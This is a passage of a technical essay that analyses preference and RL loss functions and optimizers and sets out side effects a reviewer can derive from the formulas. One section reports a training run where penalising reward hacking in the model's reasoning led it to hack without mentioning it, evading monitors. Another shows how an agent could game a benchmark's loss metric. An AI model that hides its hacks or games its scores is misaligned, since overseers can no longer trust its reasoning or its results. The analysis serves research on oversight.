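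Training lowers the loss, so where the slope is positive, training lowers ρ and favors the rejected answer. Every pair starts at ρ = 0, so on the first batch DiscoPOP's gradient is exactly DPO's gradient times −1.57. Lu and colleagues trained with AdamW. Ignoring ε and weight decay, AdamW's first step depends only on the sign of each weight's gradient, so DiscoPOP's first step is the exact reverse of DPO's.

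If one pair were trained on its own with small steps, ρ would move to −2.4 and stay there. This is only a local minimum, since the loss goes to zero as ρ grows, but to get there ρ would first have to pass the local maximum at 1.4.

Lu and colleagues noticed part of this. They call it surprising that the curve has a non-convex segment, meaning that it isn't a simple bowl, and that it has "negative gradients at the starting point". In their own code, the slope there is positive. A negative slope would not be surprising, because DPO has one too, so they may have been using the opposite sign convention. They suggest that the feature might help by acting as a curriculum or adding randomness. The formula neither supports nor rules out that idea, and a reviewer who knew only the curve would probably have rejected the loss.

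### How the trained models escaped

That would have been too pessimistic, since the DiscoPOP models learned to prefer chosen answers. The shape of the curve may explain how. The slope has the wrong sign only between ρ = −2.4 and ρ = 1.4. This range is narrow because ρ adds up changes over every token of both answers. If the probability of each token in a 200-token rejected answer falls by 1%, ρ rises by 2, which is enough to take a pair from ρ = 0 out of the range. A few updates can easily scatter the pairs this far. Every pair outside the range, on either side, pushes the model toward its chosen answer. Because all pairs share the same weights, these updates can also raise ρ for the pairs still inside the range.

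Lu and colleagues counted where pairs ended up in a test on film reviews from the IMDb website. They found 92.43% of the training pairs above the hump, 6.22% below the local minimum and 1.35% in between. (The paper gives the two boundaries, −2.3714 and 1.44012, as values of βρ, but they fit ρ at β = 0.05.)

They suggest that the dip may catch pairs with unreliable labels. As evidence, they compare the quality of the two answers in each pair, as scored by a sentiment classifier. The average gap was 0.981 for pairs in the dip and 3.9 for all the others. The paper's table splits the others into pairs below the minimum, with an average gap of 4.086, and pairs above the hump, with 1.141. These figures can't be right as printed, because with 92% of the pairs at 1.141, the overall average would be far below 3.9. Swapping the two gaps gives an average of exactly 3.9.

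The evidence is much weaker after the swap. Pairs in the dip have an average gap of 0.981, and pairs that the model ranks even more wrongly have an average gap of 1.141. Both groups are mostly close calls, which a model trained with any preference loss would tend to do badly on. Showing that the dip is useful would require the same count for a model trained with DPO.

### Which pairs get the strongest push

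The outer parts of the curve may matter more than the dip. DPO's gradient is largest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way. DiscoPOP reverses this, with a gradient magnitude of 0.51 at ρ = −5 and 0.75 at ρ = +5, where the model already ranks the pair correctly.

The same comparison works for other losses from this search. PADLL multiplies the DPO loss by 0.9 for correctly ranked pairs and by 0.45 for the rest. CELL mixes the DPO loss and the exponential loss in equal parts, without a sigmoid, so it has no dip. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares each trained model's answers with GPT-4's. The second win rate is adjusted for answer length.

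| Loss | Push at ρ = −5 | Push at ρ = +5 | Ratio | Win rate | Length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PADLL | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 14.07% | 14.89% |
| DiscoPOP | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 13.21% | 14.78% |
| Hinge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.67% | 13.16% |
| DPO | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.28 | 11.23% | 12.81% |
| CELL | 0.92 | 0.61 | 1.52 | 10.27% | 12.26% |

The less a loss concentrates on misranked pairs, the better its model did, with one exception in the uncorrected column. PADLL has no dip and did at least as well as DiscoPOP, which suggests that the dip isn't what helped DiscoPOP.

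A separate search supports this. In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) evolved preference losses on simulated robots, where the true reward is known. At each step they trained 256 agents with slightly different losses and scored each agent on 100 attempts. Unlike the standard losses, the ones they found kept pushing the agent to favor the chosen behavior long after it had become more likely than the rejected one, and this was the main difference between them. They used this to design a loss for language models, which also beat their baselines.

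The explanation is still a hypothesis, because retraining noise could produce the pattern in the table. Hugging Face's model, trained with the same DPO formula, had a win rate of 11.99%, or 14.73% after correction for length. DiscoPOP's length-corrected win rate is 0.05 points higher than that model's. Its better-known lead over the other DPO model, 13.21% to 11.23%, is about 1.4 standard errors, and those standard errors reflect variation from the choice of questions but not variation between training runs.

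The pattern also disappears in summarization. PADLL won 88.54% of comparisons against human-written summaries, DPO 88.27%, DiscoPOP 87.63%, CELL 86.33% and the hinge loss 83.02%. Nobody could have predicted from the formulas that DiscoPOP would lead DPO in chat but trail it slightly in summarization.

One result that fits the curve is DiscoPOP's accuracy on held-out preference pairs, which was the lowest of the four losses that Lu and colleagues plotted. Accuracy normally means the share of pairs with ρ above zero, and DiscoPOP is the only one of the four that pushes some pairs below zero and keeps them there. Lu and colleagues mention the low accuracy to show that such statistics are a poor guide to chat scores.

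The search by Alfano and colleagues could not have produced a dip, because it built losses from small neural networks restricted so that each function can only increase. A larger lead for the chosen answer therefore always counts as better. A search over free-form code doesn't guarantee this, but a unit test could check for it by measuring the slope at a few hundred points.

### Stuck at low β, broken at high β

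In the IMDb test, the small language model GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Lu and colleagues trained it with nine values of β, from 0.01 to 5. DiscoPOP gave better results than DPO at 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, with a reward of about 0.15.

The formula makes this failure unsurprising. The dip stays at the same x, so its position in ρ moves as β changes:

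| β | Local minimum at ρ | Top of the hump at ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −11.9 | 7.2 |
| 0.025 | −4.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.05 | −2.4 | 1.4 |
| 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 |

At β = 0.01, a pair's log-ratio difference has to rise five times as far as it did in the search before the loss pushes it in the right direction. Lu and colleagues also blame the local minimum for the problems at low β. A reviewer could have predicted from the formula that a low β was risky, but not that the problems would start between 0.025 and 0.01.

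The failure at high β is more puzzling. At β values of 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked, and the model then collapsed and returned NaN, the computer's code for an invalid number. Judging by its formula, DiscoPOP should be safest at these values, because the dip is tiny and the curve away from zero is almost the same as DPO's. Lu and colleagues suspect a large gradient in the non-convex part, but the slope there never exceeds about 0.82β, while DPO's slope approaches β for badly misranked pairs.

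The NaN, at least, more likely comes from the way the code computes the second half of the formula. For a badly misranked pair, the exponential e^(−x) is huge, but its weight σ(x/τ) is so small that their product is practically zero. The printed code computes the two factors separately. Once x falls below about −89, the exponential overflows to infinity in 32-bit arithmetic (and in bfloat16, which has nearly the same range). The weight has already rounded to zero by then, and zero times infinity is NaN.

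With β = 0.05, this takes a ρ of about −1,800, which is very unlikely. It takes only −35 with β = 2.5 and −18 with β = 5. The reviews in this test had at most 60 new tokens, so a ρ of −35 means the two answers' log probabilities have moved apart by about 0.6 per token. A training run with a spike in its loss could plausibly reach that value. If the corrected code kept the separate factors, a single such pair would ruin the model.

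Lu and colleagues propose gradient clipping, which might prevent the spike but can't repair a gradient that is already NaN. It is safer to add the logarithms first and compute exp(log σ(x/τ) − x), which correctly gives zero. A reader can't predict this failure from the formula, but a test at x = −100 would quickly reveal it.

### The top scorer in the search

A reader can also find computations that don't affect the loss. DBAQL (Dynamic Blended Adaptive Quantile Loss), which had the highest score in DiscoPOP's search, computes an adaptive quantile that no later line of its code uses, so the "Adaptive Quantile" in its name doesn't describe the loss.

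The remaining formula blends the DPO and exponential losses. The weight on the DPO part is the sigmoid of the variance of ρ within the batch. Each chip processed two pairs at a time. If their values of ρ differ by 4, the variance is 8 and the DPO part gets 99.97% of the weight. The DPO part also divides x by 0.9, so once the values of ρ have spread out, DBAQL is almost exactly DPO with β = 0.056 instead of 0.05.

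This makes DBAQL's performance on AlpacaEval hard to explain. The DBAQL model did worse than both DPO models on all four measures. Against the model that training started from, it won 72.06% of comparisons, while the DPO models won 78.72% and 75.75%. Either the first few steps, when the blend is still close to half and half, have a lasting effect, or results vary more between training runs than the published errors indicate.

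The variance also makes the loss depend on how many pairs each chip holds, so training with eight pairs per chip uses a slightly different loss than training with two. With one pair per chip, PyTorch returns NaN because the variance of a single number is undefined, and the run fails.

### The predictions that a loss rewards

A different calculation asks which prediction gives the lowest loss on average when the outcome is uncertain. Cross-entropy passes this test. Suppose that after some phrase, the next token is "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20% of the time, and that the model gives "the" a probability p. The average loss is

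−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives 0.8/p = 0.2/(1 − p), so p = 0.8. The expected loss is lowest when the model's output equals the true probability, whether that is 0.8 or any other value.

Focal loss doesn't have this property. It comes from object detection, where most parts of an image are easy background and the rare objects are what matters. It multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so examples that the model already predicts well count for less. With an exponent γ of 1, the average loss in the example becomes

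−0.8(1 − p) log p − 0.2p log(1 − p)

| Prediction p for "the" | Focal loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (true) | 0.293 | 0.500 |
| 0.69 | 0.254 | 0.533 |

With an exponent of 1, the loss is lowest when the model gives the more likely token a probability of about 0.69 instead of its true 0.8. A model that reached this minimum would write "a" 31% of the time instead of 20%. With an exponent of 2, the best prediction drops to about 0.63. The order of the tokens doesn't change, so the model would still identify the most likely one correctly. Its probabilities would be wrong if taken at face value, but the true ones can be recovered at the exact minimum. With an exponent of 1, each token's true probability is proportional to 1/((1 − p)/p − log p), where p is the model's probability for that token. This converts 0.69 and 0.31 back to 0.8 and 0.2.

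An AI agent that writes a whole training script could choose focal loss. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIRA-Design, a project in which 20 agents designed attention mechanisms and wrote training scripts. One test was autoresearch, a benchmark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) gives its rules. An agent may change almost anything in a training file, from the model's shape to the optimizer settings, and must reach the lowest validation loss it can in 300 seconds of training. Only the evaluator and the data preparation are fixed. The best result in AIRA-Design was 0.968 bits per byte, below the previously published minimum.

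The formula for focal loss isn't enough to tell whether it will hurt the score in a five-minute run. It probably will in a long run, because bits per byte is cross-entropy in other units and focal loss is minimized by the wrong probabilities. In a short run, however, focal loss could speed up early learning. With an exponent of 1, its gradient with respect to log p is about 11 times larger for a token with a probability of 5% than for one with 95%, whereas the gradient of cross-entropy is the same for both.

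If an agent used focal loss, a reviewer would have to check where the script applies the focal term. According to *loss evaluation*, in the documentation for nanochat, another of Karpathy's projects, the evaluator doesn't compute the cross-entropy itself. It gets each token's loss from the model, adds these losses up, and divides by the number of bytes and by log 2. Autoresearch probably works similarly. If an agent changes the loss inside the model, the evaluator then adds up focal losses and reports them as bits per byte. In the example, a model that predicts 0.8 both before and after the change would see its score fall by 41% without having learned anything, and the agent would not have broken the rule against changing the evaluator's code. If the focal term is only in the training loop, the evaluator still receives the ordinary cross-entropy, so the score is valid.

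The same calculation works for preference losses. Suppose a share q of raters prefers one answer to another. DPO's loss is lowest when the model's implied preference, σ(x), equals q. DiscoPOP's loss is lowest when u(1 + u) very nearly equals (1 − q)/q, where u = e^(−x).

| Raters who prefer the first answer | Best prediction under DPO | Best prediction under DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 62% or 38% |
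| 60% | 60% | 69% |
| 80% | 80% | 83% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% |

DiscoPOP therefore exaggerates weak preferences. If raters are evenly split between two responses, the loss is lowest when the model favors one of them, and it is equally low whichever one that is. Most datasets have only one rating for each pair, but a model also trains on many similar pairs with conflicting labels, where the same reasoning should apply approximately. On questions that divide people, this exaggeration could matter more than a point or two on a chat benchmark, but Lu and colleagues did not measure it in their tests.

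### A checklist for reading a loss

A reviewer can make all of these checks in an afternoon, before anyone trains a model:

- Compute the slope where training starts. For a preference loss this is ρ = 0, and the slope in ρ should be negative.
- Plot the loss for every β that anyone might use, over the range that ρ is likely to reach, and look for extra minima. If β has no effect, as in the PFL loss from DiscoPOP's search, whose code never uses it, find out why.
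- Run the code at extreme inputs, such as x = −100 and x = 100, in the precision of the real run, and check both the loss and its gradient.
- Choose an event with a known probability and solve for the prediction that minimizes the average loss.
- List the changes to a model that leave the loss the same.

The last check applies to every loss that depends only on ρ. In the first DPO example, ρ reached 5 because the chosen answer gained 2 in log probability and the rejected one lost 3. It would also be 5 if the chosen answer lost 2 and the rejected one lost 7. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the model has become less likely to write the answer people chose.

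## Side effects of loss functions that surfaced in trained models

In practice, DPO often makes the chosen answer less likely, and researchers discovered this from trained models. DPO is a good test of how well reading a loss function catches side effects, because people wrote it, its loss is one line long and many researchers have studied it. The same goes for GRPO, the reinforcement-learning loss that POISE and ASI-Evolve set out to improve.

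### DPO and the chosen answer

DPO's loss falls whenever the log-ratio difference ρ rises, even if the chosen answer becomes less likely. One part of the gradient raises the log probability of the chosen answer and the other lowers that of the rejected answer. Both parts change the same weights, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer can also lower that of a similar chosen answer.

A toy model shows how. Suppose a model can reply Yes, No or Never. Each reply has a fixed starting score plus h times its position on a scale, which is +1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total gives the probabilities. The rater prefers No to Never, and training can change only h. Raising h by 1 lowers the score of No by 1 and that of Never by 2, so ρ goes up by 1 and DPO keeps raising h. With β = 0.1:

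| h | Yes | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | ρ | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 85% | 5% | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 46% | 53% | 1% | 1 | 0.644 |
| 2 | 86% | 13% | 0.1% | 2 | 0.598 |

The loss falls steadily while the model switches from No to Yes, which is the opposite of both answers in the pair.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) got the same result with real language models in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained each model on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer No to Never, the probability of No fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and Yes was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer Yes to No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that became more likely were harmless variants such as a lowercase "yes".

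Six papers from 2024, including one led by Rafailov, had already reported that chosen answers tend to become less probable during DPO training. The loss curve doesn't show this drop, so detecting it requires tracking the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers separately. Some of those papers attributed the drop to the size of the training set, the length of the answers or an earlier stage of training. The one-token experiments rule these out as necessary causes.

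The effect matters most in safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled the answers as refusals or not, and a refusal always beat an answer that complied. If both answers were of the same type, a separate reward model picked the better one. DPO training then had the opposite of its intended effect:

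| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These figures are for the training prompts, and refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out ones. No pair rewarded compliance over refusal, so the labels did not cause the drop. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs resembled "No" versus "Never". Training lowered the probability of the rejected refusal, the probability of the chosen refusal fell with it, and answers that complied became more likely.

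A reviewer could have seen from the formula that the loss allowed the probability of the chosen answer to fall. Whether it does fall depends on how the model represents the two answers. Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from these representations, which takes one pass of the model over the data and no training. They then trained models with the same loss on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell, and in groups with low scores it rose. The number of edits between the two texts did not predict the effect, so a reviewer couldn't have found the harmful pairs with a simple text comparison.

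When Razin and colleagues used the same score to keep only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers, DPO raised the refusal rate. They also tried adding an ordinary cross-entropy term on the chosen answers, so that the loss no longer depended only on a difference. This also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. DPO does well in a lot of general instruction training, so the fall in the chosen answer's likelihood is probably often harmless there.

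### GRPO and the length of wrong answers

In GRPO, every token of an answer shares the answer's advantage A, which is positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one. Leaving out clipping, which limits how far one batch can move the model, the quantity that training raises is

(1/G) · Σ (1/L) · Σ A · log π(token)

The outer sum runs over the G answers to one problem, and the inner sum over the L tokens of each answer. Because of the factor 1/L, each token has a weight of A/L. If one answer out of eight is correct, the weights are:

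| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token, 100 tokens | Weight per token, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.65 | +0.0265 | +0.00265 |
| Wrong | −0.38 | −0.0038 | −0.00038 |

A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is penalized a tenth as much per token as one of 100. Suppose the model has made a fatal mistake and can either stop at 100 tokens or ramble to 1,000. Both answers will be wrong, but training discourages stopping ten times as strongly as continuing, so the model learns to ramble. Once the model has reached a correct solution, the same weighting teaches it to stop early.

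DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024 and later used it to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose answers grew longer during training. People often took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the growth could also come from GRPO dividing each answer's loss by its length. Deriving this effect from the formula takes a minute of algebra, but the paper appeared 13 months after the formula was published.

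The fix, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of by the length of the answer. It also drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. That division gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. Compared with a problem where half the answers are correct, it multiplies the weight of a problem with one correct answer by about 1.5 in a group of eight and by about four in a group of 64.

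To test the fix, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on math problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both methods while the rewards improved, but only GRPO's kept growing after the rewards leveled off. On five math benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model was about as accurate as the GRPO model, and its wrong answers were much shorter. Answers also grew less with Dr. GRPO in a comparison on a Llama model. The length division can't explain all of the lengthening, because answers grew early in training under both methods. The experiment also removed two divisions at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either, although the algebra suggests that the length division is responsible.

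Other researchers have supported the mechanism but questioned its size. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) derived the same effect independently and found that a related training method gave longer outputs when it used wrong answers as well as correct ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is not very significant in GRPO, because the pushes from correct and wrong answers are generally balanced. The effect is more pronounced in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers at a time.

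The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the pushes toward shorter and longer answers fully cancel if correct and wrong answers have the same mix of lengths and the point where the model stops doesn't depend on whether it is on the right track. The effect on wrong answers appears once the model behaves differently after a mistake. Its strength therefore depends on what the model can recognize about its own work, which the formula doesn't include.

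Liu and colleagues also found the length division in five widely used open-source implementations of PPO, the older method on which GRPO is based. They count this as a mismatch between formula and code, because the PPO formula as they state it has no such division. They suspect that programmers carried over a habit from pretraining, where every training text has the same length and dividing by it is harmless. Comparing the code with a second implementation written from the formula would have revealed the mismatch.

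But the result of that check depends on which formula the reviewer uses. *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026) gives PPO with the division by length, so a reviewer who relied on that version would have passed all five implementations. When published formulas disagree, the reviewer has to go back to the quantity that training is meant to raise, which here is the expected reward. Its gradient contains no division by the length of the answer.

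### Which parts of GRPO matter

Carrino and colleagues published their paper in March 2026 to find out which parts of GRPO are necessary. They trained three small models on 1,800 grade-school math problems, removing different parts of the loss. The table gives average scores on five English-language math benchmarks. (For the untrained Llama model, the paper prints an average of 13.4, but its five scores average 17.2.)

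| Training | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| GRPO without clipping or probability ratios (RGRA) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| GRPO with positive advantages only | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| RGRA with raw rewards instead of advantages | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |

The result for RGRA, which omits GRPO's probability ratio and clipping, is partly predictable. GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer, and clipping limits the ratio's effect. At the first update on new answers, the ratio is exactly 1, so clipping does nothing and the gradient is the same as without the ratio. The two methods can differ only if training uses the same answers for more than one update.

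RGRA's small lead is not good evidence that it's better. One of the five benchmarks appears to have only 40 problems, so one problem moves the average by half a point. On two Chinese benchmarks, RGRA beat GRPO by almost four points with both Qwen models but lost by 3.5 points with Llama.

Removing the negative advantages lowered the smaller Qwen model's score by 8.6 points, leaving it worse than before training, but lowered the larger one's by only 1.6 points and Llama's by 0.3. The change to the formula was the same for all three models. A reader could see from the formula that the change removes all direct pressure against wrong answers, but could not have predicted that it would severely damage one model and barely affect another.

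The ablation doesn't settle the question of length, because all three modified losses keep the factor 1/L. The answers were also limited to 512 tokens, which leaves little room for long answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), a separate study of correct and wrong training answers, repeated its comparison with Liu and colleagues' corrected loss and found the same performance trends. Dividing by length can therefore change how much a model writes without changing a conclusion about how well it performs.

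### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, and developers read these thoughts to check whether a model is cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

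The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. It was a small run and not part of any production model. Google compared the beginning and end of training:

- Hacking-related words became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.
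- The share of reward hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that counted only hacking-related words would have recorded a large improvement. But if the other two figures are also right, the number of openly discussed hacks can't have fallen by 61%. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, and the total rose by 26%, in line with the solution features. There would then be 126 hacks at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, but open ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80, or about 10%. Most of the drop in hacking-related words would therefore come from the model using fewer of them, or different ones, when it discussed a hack.

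A code review could have caught the bug that let a grader meant to judge solutions also see the model's reasoning. To find it, the reviewer has to follow the text from the model to the grader, or print exactly what the grader receives for one example. Reading the penalty's formula isn't enough, because the penalty itself may be correct. A simple automatic test can put a distinctive word in the reasoning and check that it never reaches the grader.

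With the slip identified, a reviewer could also work out which behavior it rewards. Suppose a solution earns 1 point for passing its tests and loses 1 point if the grader detects a hack. The grader detects 90% of hacks that the reasoning mentions, but only 30% from the solution alone. On a problem that the model can't solve honestly, the expected scores are:

| Behavior | Grader sees the reasoning | Grader sees only the solution |
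|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 0 | 0 |
| Hacks and mentions it | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Hacks silently | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With the slip, a model scores higher by hiding the hack than by admitting it or giving up. Without the slip, hacking still scores higher than giving up, but hiding the hack adds nothing. The detection rates are invented, but the scores in the first column keep the same order whenever mentioning a hack makes detection more likely and some hidden hacks go undetected.

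The rise to 36.4% had to be measured because it depended on how often the model already hacked silently, how good the grader was and how long training lasted. A model that never tried a silent hack would not have received the higher reward for one. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the thoughts, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence, although from small runs, that showing the grader the thoughts caused the change in wording. It doesn't show that this caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking, which ordinary training on tasks with loopholes could also produce.

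Google's policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to a report that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). A reviewer can check the code for such direct use. Mowshowitz also suggests that indirect pressure may be making reasoning harder to monitor. For instance, a penalty on the final answer alone changes weights that the model also uses to write its thoughts. The code can't show how far such an effect spreads.

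### Derivable and data-dependent effects

Some of these effects are derivable, which means they follow from the formula for any model and any data. Others are data-dependent, because they also require facts about the model, the training examples or both. Most of the cases contain some of each:

| Case | Derivable | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | The loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely | Whether this happens, and which answers gain |
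| GRPO, division by length | Long wrong answers get a weaker penalty per token | How much longer the model's answers become |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | Wrong answers get no direct penalty | Whether accuracy falls by 0.3 points or 8.6 |
| Penalty on reasoning | If mentions help the grader, silent hacks earn more than open ones | How often the model hacks silently |

Anyone who read the formulas could have worked out the derivable effects, but Liu and colleagues still had something new to report after 13 months. One likely reason is that people stop studying a loss once they understand how it serves its purpose. To find side effects, reviewers have to ask different questions, such as what else would lower the loss, or which two answers it scores differently for no good reason.

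These derivations also look easier in hindsight than they were, because a short formula has many consequences and most of them never cause trouble. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is as easy to analyze as its division by length, but the experiments above don't show that it does any harm on its own. A reader in 2024 who listed both would not have known which one deserved attention. The derivation is still useful because a reviewer can learn from it what to record during training, such as the log probability of chosen answers or the separate lengths of correct and wrong answers, which don't appear in an ordinary loss curve.

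Some data-dependent effects can be predicted without a full training run. Razin and colleagues used a similarity score to identify the dangerous pairs from the model and the data before any training. Prediction is harder in reinforcement learning because the model writes new training examples as it changes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common, and reports tests of it on several training pipelines. To apply such a method to a new loss, a reviewer would need samples from the model being trained as well as the code.

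## What different optimizers teach models that reach similar loss

Unlike a new loss function, a new optimizer doesn't change the training objective, so people usually judge it by how fast the loss falls. But a large model can reach the same loss with many different sets of weights, some of which make different predictions on new inputs. An optimizer's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias.

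### Implicit bias with two weights

Lion and gradient descent reached different weights in the earlier two-weight model, w₁a + w₂b, where any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit the training data perfectly. The table adds a third rule, which updates only the weight with the largest gradient. All three start with both weights at zero and take small steps.

| Optimizer | w₁ | w₂ | Prediction for a = 1, b = 0 | What the solution keeps smallest |
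|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | The largest weight |
| Gradient descent | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | The sum of the squared weights |
| Largest gradient only | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | The sum of the weights' sizes |

The quantities in the last column follow from the direction in which each rule leaves the starting point, and none of them appears in the optimizers' code. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) describe different optimizers more generally as gradient descent with different ways of measuring distance, so they tend to reach different solutions. The solution also depends on the starting point. If training starts at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, the gradient is already zero and all three rules stay there.

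In pretraining, no model fits the text perfectly, but models with the same validation loss can still differ because the loss is an average. Suppose that 90% of tokens are common and 10% are rare. A model with a loss of 2.0 on common tokens and 8.0 on rare ones has an average loss of 2.6. A model with losses of 2.1 and 7.1 has the same average, but it typically gives the rare tokens about 2.5 times as much probability.

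### Lion at equal perplexity

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) showed that pretraining loss doesn't fully determine how well a language model does on later tasks. Among models with the same pretraining loss, those from standard training did better than adversarially trained ones, and larger models did better than smaller ones. But adversarial training is a much bigger intervention than a change of optimizer.

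Google's researchers came across a more ordinary case when they tested Lion. They trained language models of three sizes on 300 billion tokens each, with Lion and with Adafactor, and saw no difference in perplexity at any point in training. They then tested the models on three text-generation tasks and 21 language-understanding tasks, with one worked example in each prompt. The average scores were:

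| Parameters | Generation, Adafactor | Generation, Lion | Understanding, Adafactor | Understanding, Lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 11.1 | 12.1 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| 2.1 billion | 15.6 | 16.5 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 7.5 billion | 24.1 | 24.7 | 61.3 | 61.7 |

Lion is ahead in all six comparisons, but the gaps are small and shrink as the models grow. If each generation task had 5,000 questions, the choice of questions alone would give the 0.6-point gap at 7.5 billion parameters a standard error of about 0.5 points. Differences between training runs would add to that error. The researchers listed this experiment among those in which Lion performs about as well as the baseline, and called perplexity arguably the more reliable measure. These scores are therefore only weak evidence that Lion changes what a model learns. Nothing in Lion's update rule would have led a reader to expect better answers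 when the model is given one example.

Lion's image results are stronger evidence, although the models compared did not reach the same loss. On ImageNet, a classifier trained with Lion had a higher training error than one trained with AdamW, but its validation accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 75.5% for AdamW, averaged over three runs. Faster optimization can't explain the higher accuracy, because Lion fitted the training data less well. The researchers suggest that taking the sign adds noise to the updates, which discourages overfitting. A reader could have guessed this effect from the code, but not how much it would depend on the setup. Lion's lead fell to about 0.7 points when the training images were strongly distorted at random, and it was 0.1 points on ResNet-50.

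### Rare facts

Muon provides more evidence than Lion, because many researchers have tried to explain why it works. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, such as when they were born and where they worked. A few people appeared very often in the training data and most appeared rarely. Muon, Adam and gradient descent with momentum all reached nearly perfect accuracy on the people who appeared often. On those who appeared rarely, Muon did substantially better than Adam, which did better than gradient descent.

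Another experiment used Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. Most of Muon's benefit came from the feed-forward layers and the value and output matrices in attention. Earlier work had identified these as the places where a language model stores facts. Using Muon only for the query and key matrices helped little.

A matrix with four entries is enough to show why the update rule might have this effect. It has to store two facts by turning a vector for each question into a vector for its answer. Fact C is common and makes up 80% of the data, and fact R is rare and makes up 20%. Suppose the question and answer vectors both point along (1, 1) for C and along (1, −1) for R. With a squared-error loss and weights of zero, the direction that lowers the loss fastest is

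```
0.5  0.3           0.5  0.5           0.5 −0.5
0.3  0.5  =  0.8 · 0.5  0.5  +  0.2 · −0.5  0.5
```

The first matrix on the right stores C and the second stores R. The optimizers do different things with the sum:

- Gradient descent follows it as it is, so it learns C four times as fast as R.
- Adam without its running averages takes the sign of each entry. All four are positive, so the step is a matrix of ones, which is twice the matrix for C and contains nothing of R.
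- Exact orthogonalization, Muon's idealized rule, gives the identity matrix, which is the sum of the two with equal weights.

The sign rule starts learning R only when C is about three quarters learned. Lion also uses signs, so it would have the same weakness in this example. But if the vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1), each fact would have its own entry in the matrix, and the sign rule would also treat the facts equally. Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this for many facts. In their one-layer model, Muon learns common and rare facts evenly as long as the vectors are at right angles, whereas Adam's balance depends on how the vectors overlap.

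The experiment with invented people did not compare the optimizers at the same loss. Muon usually lowers the loss faster than Adam, so part of its lead on rare facts may only reflect being further along in training. For the one-layer model, Wang and colleagues did plot the gap between the best-learned and worst-learned facts against the loss. At the same loss, Muon's gap was much smaller than gradient descent's, and smaller than the sign rule's when the vectors overlapped.

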